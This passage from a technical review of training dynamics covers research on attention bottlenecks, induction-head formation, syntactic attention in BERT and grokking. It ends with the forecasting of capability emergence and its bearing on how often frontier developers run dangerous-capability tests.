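This result is good evidence that the new attention patterns were close to sufficient at the checkpoint before the jump. The rest of the network must already have been able to use them. The test doesn't show that the patterns were necessary. Showing that would require putting the old patterns into the later checkpoint and seeing whether it failed.

Baherwani and colleagues go further and describe attention as the bottleneck. The Pythia experiment supports this only weakly, because it doesn't compare attention with other parts, such as the outputs of the MLP layers. An attention pattern can also contain much of the solution, because the later checkpoint computes it using all its earlier layers, and in the copying task the pattern points directly at the answer. The blog post describes the Pythia findings as "purely observational".

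Attention patterns are easy to move between checkpoints because they refer only to positions in the text. Moving a residual-stream state is riskier because the two checkpoints may store the same information in different directions. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) controls for this by also moving the state that the other checkpoint computes on the same input. Any effect of that transfer comes from crossing checkpoints, so the study uses it as the baseline for measuring the effect of changing the input.

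### One prompt and sixteen selected heads

Baherwani and colleagues used single prompts because the jump came at different times for different prompts, even within one task. Each of their dates therefore shows only when a model could complete one particular prompt.

They also checked whether different copying prompts relied on the same heads. In the seven runs of the 410-million-parameter model that solved every prompt, pairs of prompts shared an average of about 6 of their top 16 heads. The overlap, measured as shared heads divided by all the heads on either list, averaged 0.229, compared with 0.048 for randomly chosen heads. But it ranged across runs from 0.455 down to 0.067, which is barely above chance, so in some runs the selected heads may be mostly specific to the prompt.

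Baherwani and colleagues chose attention heads by their effect on a prompt and then measured the heads' combined effect on the same prompt. Suppose 200 heads have no systematic role in a task, but replacing any one head's attention pattern changes the probability of the right token by a random amount, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. If the effects add up, replacing the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest increases would raise the probability by about 0.3, while replacing those of 16 randomly chosen heads would not change it on average. The increase would be real for that prompt but would not carry over to another.

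Dahiya and Blondin avoided this problem by testing their selected heads on new prompts. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) did the same for a copying task in a model with 144 heads. On new prompts, removing the five selected heads had an average effect of 0.412 nats, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. The heads also ranked nearly the same on both sets of prompts, so selection had inflated the result very little.

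However, removing those heads also harmed arithmetic. It harmed copying by only 0.139 nats more than arithmetic, a difference within the usual range for random heads. The selected heads clearly mattered, but perhaps not specifically for copying.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two controls for tests that add activations instead of removing them. One patches the same number of random heads from outside the circuit. The other patches the circuit's own heads, but with activations from a prompt that follows the same rule with different tokens. If the effect remains, it can't depend on the particular tokens in the original prompt. The most useful addition to the Pythia experiment would be to patch 16 random heads, after removing the attention sinks, on prompts that weren't used in the selection.

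### Supplying the right pattern during training

To test the bottleneck claim more directly, Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks where they knew the right attention pattern. In the linear-map task, the network receives 16 random bits and must output 16 more. Each output bit is 1 if an odd number of three particular input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. A fixed matrix A records which three input bits matter for each output bit, so it also gives the right attention pattern.

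A one-layer network learned the output bits separately, each after a long plateau. The loss on one bit dropped between steps 2,500 and 3,000, just as two attention heads began to concentrate on the correct inputs.

Baherwani and colleagues then added c × A to every head's attention scores before the softmax, which turns scores into shares of attention. A head that starts by attending equally to all 16 inputs gives the three relevant ones 19% of its attention, and a bias of c = 3 would raise this to 82%. With the bias, the plateau disappeared and the network learned the task almost immediately. In a harder version, where each output depended on eight inputs, ordinary training made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while the biased network finished in under 1,000.

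The result was similar on cellular automata, where each new cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. With rows of 512 cells, ordinary training made no progress in 10,000 steps. With the bias, the plateau lasted about 100 steps regardless of row length.

Without the bias, linear maps were hardest when each output depended on about half of the inputs. The number of possible patterns is also highest at that point. With 16 inputs, there are 12,870 patterns if each output depends on eight of them, compared with 560 if it depends on three. Adding heads lowered the final loss on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a pattern independently, which would help explain why larger models acquire capabilities sooner.

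Attention is clearly a bottleneck in these tasks, but biasing it toward the relevant inputs isn't sufficient, because the biased networks still needed some training. The tasks were also designed so that finding the relevant inputs is the difficult part, and the bias supplies that information. Many language tasks may be difficult for other reasons.

The method comes from *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025), which includes the comparison missing from the Pythia experiment. Its one-layer network had to add neighbouring numbers in a list and give the remainder after division by 17. Multiplying the attention on the correct positions by 10 from the start shortened the plateau, while multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened it.

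They then took parts from a fully trained network, kept them fixed, and trained the rest from random weights. The plateau disappeared when the fixed parts were the attention weights and embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens), but remained when they were the MLP, or the embeddings and output layer. In the two-weight network, supplying either trained weight removes the delay, but here only attention did. This is the best evidence from these experiments that one particular part was the bottleneck, although the network was tiny and had a single attention head.

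### Suppressing syntactic attention

To test whether a structure is necessary for the jump, researchers have to prevent it from forming. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues did this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) with BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. Some of BERT's attention heads learn to attend from one word to a grammatically related one, such as from a verb to its object. Chen and colleagues measured this syntactic attention by how often the best head for each grammatical relation picked out the right word.

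In ordinary training, syntactic attention rose abruptly. Soon afterwards, the model improved abruptly on BLiMP, a test in which it has to prefer a grammatical sentence such as "These patients do respect themselves" to one ending in "himself". Yet across 25 finished models with different seeds, those with more syntactic attention did no better on BLiMP. Such a comparison can miss a real cause if all the models have enough of the structure, so the researchers changed the training objective:

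new loss = ordinary loss + λ × attention between grammatically related words

A positive λ penalises syntactic attention and a negative λ rewards it. The results are averages over three seeds:

| Training | Ordinary loss, step 100,000 | BLiMP, step 100,000 | BLiMP, step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.77 | 74% | 75% |
| Syntactic attention rewarded | 2.39 | 74% | 77% |
| Syntactic attention penalised | 2.02 | 67% | 62% |
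| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% | 76% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for complex grammar. The penalised models had no clear jump on BLiMP and did worse at the end, so syntactic attention seems necessary for the jump and for full performance within 300,000 steps. It isn't necessary for every grammatical ability, because the penalised models stayed above the 50% expected from guessing.

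The ordinary loss is less informative here, because it got worse whether the researchers penalised or rewarded syntactic attention. On BLiMP, the penalised models scored worse than the unchanged ones, while the rewarded models scored about the same, so extra syntactic attention was not enough to improve grammar further. When the researchers shifted the rise in syntactic attention to other points in training, the improvement on BLiMP still came after it. This supports a causal link, but it doesn't show that syntactic attention is sufficient for the improvement or that it is the bottleneck.

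Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may have affected something closely related to syntactic attention. Grammatically related words are often close together, and the penalised models did attend less to nearby words. A useful control would penalise attention between grammatically unrelated words at the same distances. If BLiMP scores fell as much, the cause would be the loss of attention to nearby words, whether or not they were grammatically related.

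### Clamping parts of the induction circuit

Induction heads depend on several operations, and any of them might be delaying the others. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) separates these operations by clamping, which means holding some activations at their ideal values throughout training while the rest of the network learns.

In one experiment, a two-layer transformer received two labeled images, followed by another copy of one of them, and had to output that image's label. The labels changed from one sequence to the next, so the network had to read them from the context. It first learned to choose between the two labels at random, stayed at 50% accuracy for a while, and then jumped to nearly 100% as induction heads formed.

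For the clamping experiments, the researchers kept only one head in the second layer. As in other induction circuits, the first layer records what came before each label. The remaining head then matches the new image to the right record and copies the label to the output.

| Parts clamped | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
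| Whole first layer | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer and copying | Almost smoothly |
| First layer and matching | Smoothly |

No single clamp removed the jump. It disappeared only when the network had one part left to learn, as it does in the two-weight network when one weight is fixed. Singh and colleagues therefore attribute the jump to the interaction of three parts: the first layer, matching and copying. Each part slows the others, so it would be misleading to call any one of them the bottleneck. The data can also affect which part delays the jump further. The network learned matching more slowly when there were more kinds of image, and copying more slowly when there were more labels.

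Patching an ideal component into checkpoints from a normal run can make gradual learning look abrupt, because the rest of the network was trained alongside the undeveloped version. Singh and colleagues found that performance still jumped when they patched the ideal matching pattern into each checkpoint, but copying improved smoothly when they held the pattern in place during training. The same thing happens in the two-weight network. Setting a = 1 in checkpoints from a normal run makes the output equal b, which stays low for a long time and then rises steeply. Holding a = 1 throughout training removes the flat stretch.

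Clamping shows what happens when a part is supplied, so it can't show that the part is necessary. To test necessity, the researchers trained networks with only one of the eight second-layer heads active. Each head learned the task on its own, although later than the full network did. So no particular head was necessary, not even the strongest, and the extra heads only made learning faster.

They clamped activations because moving trained weights gave inconsistent results. The second layer learned much faster with a trained first layer from the same seed than with one from a different seed. A failed transplant of weights may therefore mean only that the new part doesn't fit the rest of the network.

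### When altered training finds another route

Preventing a structure from forming can also change what else the network learns. In the BERT experiment, the models penalised for syntactic attention had a different sudden improvement in loss at around step 6,000, earlier than the usual one. Chen and colleagues think these models had learned to rely more on distant context. If they removed the penalty well before this change, the models could still develop syntactic attention, but if they waited too long, the usual jump never came. Removing the penalty during the change produced the worst models. The low BLiMP scores may therefore partly reflect the strategy the models learned instead, as well as the missing structure.

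A model can also keep a capability intact by using a different mechanism. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*) trained a billion-parameter language model but ignored its loss on every token it could have predicted by copying an earlier sequence. This removed 31.7% of the training signal and most of the pressure to form induction heads. In the ordinary model, the prefix-matching scores of 12 of the 128 heads rose suddenly to above 0.8. In the altered model, only one head passed 0.8, and it developed gradually.

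At step 5,000, the ordinary model copied random sequences with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 13.3% for the altered model. A control model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens scored 93.5%, so the smaller training signal doesn't explain the difference.

But the altered model could still learn from examples when the answer was not in the prompt, as in "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". On 34 such tasks, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the right answer never appeared among the examples, the altered model scored higher, 22.1% to 15.1%. Both models acquired this ability at about the same time.

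The sudden formation of induction heads is therefore not necessary for this kind of in-context learning. Şahin and colleagues also found that Olsson and colleagues' loss-based measure of in-context learning mostly reflects copying. The altered model's score on this measure got worse even as the model learned to use examples. The main comparison used one seed for each type of training, but two further seeds and a larger model gave similar results.

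A capability that survives such a change might still have depended on the missing structure in the original run, if the altered network uses a substitute. Comparing the mechanisms in the two networks is one way to check. Şahin and colleagues found that the altered model still developed function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that the examples demonstrate, and relied on them to answer. Earlier work had found that such heads matter more than induction heads for these tasks in ordinary models too, so the altered model was probably not using a substitute.

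## Predicting when a capability will appear

If a capability depends on a structure that forms first, watching for that structure during training may give advance notice of the capability. Induction is a natural test case, because an induction head usually needs an earlier head that attends to the previous token. Snell and colleagues use finetuning to predict the pretraining loss at which a capability will appear, and researchers can place LLC stage boundaries only after the curve has flattened. Neither method lets researchers predict, partway through a run, the step at which that run will acquire the capability.

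### What a forecast has to state

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, argues that researchers have proposed many early-warning signals but have not scored them as forecasts. A forecast that someone can score needs:

- an event rule, which says when the capability counts as having arrived
- an alarm rule, which uses only measurements made so far in the run
- a lead time, the step of the event minus the step of the alarm
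- an interval for the event, along with the share of new runs whose event fell inside it
- a false-alarm rate, the share of runs that set off the alarm although the capability never arrives

The rule for dating a capability should use a fixed score. Howe at first dated copying in Pythia to the point where a run reached half of its own maximum score, but a late outlier in one model made this rule fail. For example, if a score settles at 10 but one late checkpoint scores 25, the threshold rises from 5 to 12.5 and only the outlier passes. The rule also can't be applied during training, because the maximum is unknown until the end. Howe switched to a fixed threshold of 2 nats of copy advantage, which is how much better the network predicts a random sequence when the sequence repeats.

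Measuring the false-alarm rate requires runs that can't acquire the capability, not just runs that haven't acquired it yet. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on modular addition while holding the norm of the weights 30% above the value at which they usually grok. At the standard learning rate, none had grokked by step 20,000, and the team had earlier concluded that a high norm prevents grokking. Most had grokked by step 30,000, and all did with longer training. An alarm at step 15,000 would have been correct, but stopping the study at step 20,000 would have made it look false.

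### Ranking runs without giving a warning

A signal can correctly predict the order in which runs will gain a capability and still come too late to be useful. Suppose several copies of the two-weight network start from different small weights, so they pass ab = 0.5 at different times. Alarms at ab = 0.4 and ab = 0.01 both rank the runs perfectly, but the first goes off only 0.20 units of time before a run reaches 0.5, while the second goes off 2.30 units before.

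*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) shows a related problem in predicting whether a network will grok at all. Its alarm goes off when a simple model of recent changes in the network's answers stops fitting well. On 17 new runs, the signal separated those that grokked from those that didn't with an AUROC of 0.93. Yet at the chosen threshold, the alarm went off in four of the five runs that grokked and six of the 12 that didn't. A looser threshold caught all five but gave 11 false alarms, and a stricter one caught two with three false alarms.

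Ranking runs by weight norm worked even better in a similar test, with an AUROC of 0.98. But when the researchers set an alarm threshold for weight norm with a comparable false-alarm rate, the alarm never went off in time. The ranking used each run's highest weight norm over all of training, which a forecaster wouldn't have.

### Thirty runs of the same transformer

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, identical except for their seeds, on an artificial language in which each token depended on the previous one and passages repeated at varying distances. Howe counted induction as present once the copy advantage reached 2 nats at two consecutive evaluations, which happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The warning that induction would appear was a previous-token score of 0.10 in the first layer.

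| Signal | Rank correlation with the event | Median lead |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token score reaches 0.10 | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss falls to 2.077 | 0.977 | 50 steps |

Howe chose the loss threshold in hindsight to make the loss predict the event as well as possible, but the loss still crossed it as much as 25 steps after the event. The original plan was to compare the signals by rank correlation alone, which would have missed the difference between them. The early, gradual rise in copying did not predict the timing of the event (correlation −0.03).

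Howe used split-conformal prediction to get an interval. This method makes forecasts for calibration runs and sets the margin from their errors. With 15 calibration runs and a target of 90% coverage, the standard procedure uses the largest error as the margin, which was 150 steps. Howe therefore forecast that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and it did in all 15 remaining runs.

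The alternative is to predict from the training settings. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* fits the equation

steps until induction heads form = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each. Predicted and observed times, measured in tokens, had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. But the equation gives the same date for every seed. Howe's 30 events were spread over 1,750 steps, and the precursor narrowed this to 300.

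The equation can also be noticeably wrong for an individual model. For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it gives about step 390, but Howe found almost no induction at around step 510. Its form also doesn't fit every task. In the equation, doubling the context length cuts the number of steps by about 35%, but Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that on a minimal task the time grows with the square of the context length.

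Howe then froze the precursor rule and tested it on new settings, each with ten ordinary runs and three in which induction could not form.

| New setting | Events inside the interval | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 | 1,012 steps |
| Different language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 | 988 steps |

This is good evidence that the rule transfers to similar settings, although 19 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 75%. Three blocked runs per setting are too few to estimate the false alarm rate well.

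### Blocking the capability on purpose

None of the 15 blocked runs in the original experiment set off the alarm. Ten used text without repetition, so learning induction would not have helped the network, and five used one-layer networks, which could not form the usual circuit.

The blocked runs were an easy test because, in that language, the current token was enough to predict the next one as well as possible, so looking further back helped only with copying. Howe had expected false alarms in the first ten runs, assuming that previous-token heads would form anyway.

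Howe therefore designed a harder language, in which the next token also depended on the token before the current one. This made previous-token heads, the precursor, useful for ordinary prediction. They formed for that purpose in all ten blocked runs and set off the alarm between steps 650 and 4,400.

The solution was to also require an early sign of copying at the same evaluation as the previous-token score, a combined rule that Howe had specified in advance. It gave no false alarms in ten blocked runs of either language, and in the harder language it ranked ten successful runs perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The copying signal alone had given temporary false alarms in two of ten runs. However, a rule that gives false alarms in 26% of blocked runs would still have a 5% chance of giving none in ten.

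Building the harder language took three attempts. In the first version, the networks could not learn the extra dependency, so the heads had no other use. The second version was so rich that induction did not appear within the training budget. Designing a fair test therefore required knowing what else the precursor might be used for.

### A lead that grows with the run

The fixed lead of 975 steps worked in the blind tests because the changes made in those tests barely affected how long induction took to appear. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long, so the original interval would have missed these events.

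Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm typically came 84.3% of the way to the event. This suggests a proportional rule, in which the event comes at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm, with an interval of 1.11 to 1.36. Howe also fixed this rule before testing it at a new learning rate, where all five events fell inside the interval. A rule that was right only 55% of the time would get all five right about once in 20 such tests.

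The proportional rule is much less precise. After an alarm at step 5,500, the fixed rule gives an interval from 6,325 to 6,625, while the proportional rule gives one from 6,105 to 7,480, which is not much narrower than the full spread of the original 30 runs. The fixed rule is therefore better for another run with familiar settings, and the proportional rule is safer when the settings change. Howe can't yet explain why the alarm comes at 84% or say whether the figure would be the same for other capabilities.

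### Why the weight norm stopped predicting grokking

In ordinary training, the weight norm seems to be a good predictor of when a network will grok. Truong and colleagues found that networks trained on different amounts of data grokked when the norm had fallen to nearly the same value, within 1–2%. They then held the norm fixed after the networks had memorised the training examples.

| Held norm | Relative to the usual value | Median step of grokking |
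|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 |

Waiting for the norm to cross a threshold would not predict when the network groks. With a threshold of 60, a forecaster would get no warning if training held the norm at 62.8, although the network still groks. If training held the norm at 46.4, the warning would come immediately and give no further information about the date. The norm does affect the timing. Over the first three rows, the delay grows roughly in proportion to e^(7.5ρ), where ρ is the relative norm, so someone who knew this law and the held value could make a forecast.

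Howe saw this failure in networks that classify handwritten digits. The median warning time from the weight norm fell to zero when training controlled the norm. A forecasting method that combined several signals had given 10,400 steps of warning in ordinary runs, about 60% of the delay. It also failed when the norm was controlled, because it used the norm to avoid false alarms. A probe of the network's internal content still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, although similar probes were prone to false alarms elsewhere.

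Even the complete history of the norm may not be enough to predict when a network will generalise. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, added a training objective that encouraged networks to represent sums with the same answer similarly. Howe then repeated 15 of these runs without the objective but forced the norm to follow the same path. None of the repeats generalised within 50,000 epochs, although one of the original runs had generalised after 9,800. Some repeats might have generalised later, since a high norm can delay grokking for a long time, but the norm's path did not determine when the networks generalised.

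Several other signals failed when Howe tested them more strictly. Thresholds fitted to modular arithmetic did not work for digit images, and those fitted to digit images did not work for modular arithmetic. One probe seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it mostly detected which training method Howe had used. On one set of arithmetic tasks, no forecaster could keep false alarms to 5%, because blocked runs showed more apparent progress than successful runs did before grokking. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) likewise reports a signal that gave 2,300 steps of warning on a bracket-matching task but none on another task.

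### What large models would require

Results from public models support the claim that the precursor appears before the capability. In Pythia, Howe found a previous-token score of 0.37 and a copy advantage of 0.022 nats after 1.07 billion tokens. By about 2.1 billion tokens, the copy advantage had risen to 9.7 nats. Two generations of OLMo also had a checkpoint with the precursor but without the capability. In OLMo-2, however, that checkpoint was at 1 billion tokens and the next one tested was at 21 billion, so the lead could have been almost any length up to about 20 billion tokens.

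All five Pythia models jumped between the same two checkpoints, so it is impossible to tell whether the precursor predicts differences between them. The extra seeds in PolyPythias don't solve this, because their checkpoints are just as far apart. A forecast for one run needs much denser measurements around the event.

A developer would also need to know a precursor for the capability in question. Induction heads are unusually well understood, and nobody has a comparable list of parts for a capability like planning a cyberattack. Finally, calibrating the interval takes many runs, but developers usually train their largest models only once. Howe suggests making blocked runs by removing the data a capability needs. These runs would probably have to use smaller models, and the interval might not hold for the large one.

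Current safety policies rely on much sparser tests. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, and for lighter checks of later versions at checkpoints after a post-training run. Its "alert thresholds" flag when a model may reach a critical capability before the next full assessment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for some new models. Anthropic's dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6 included two partially trained snapshots and the final one, according to the system card that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Outside testers may see even less of a run. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, based its September observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 on one early snapshot.

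According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), an earlier Anthropic policy required full testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of finetuning. If a dangerous capability followed Howe's proportional rule and compute grew in step with training, a single test per fourfold increase would fall between the precursor and the capability only about one time in eight. Guaranteeing a test in that gap would take about eight tests per fourfold increase. Measuring a known precursor takes much less work than a full assessment, so a developer could check for it at every saved checkpoint and run the full tests when it appeared.
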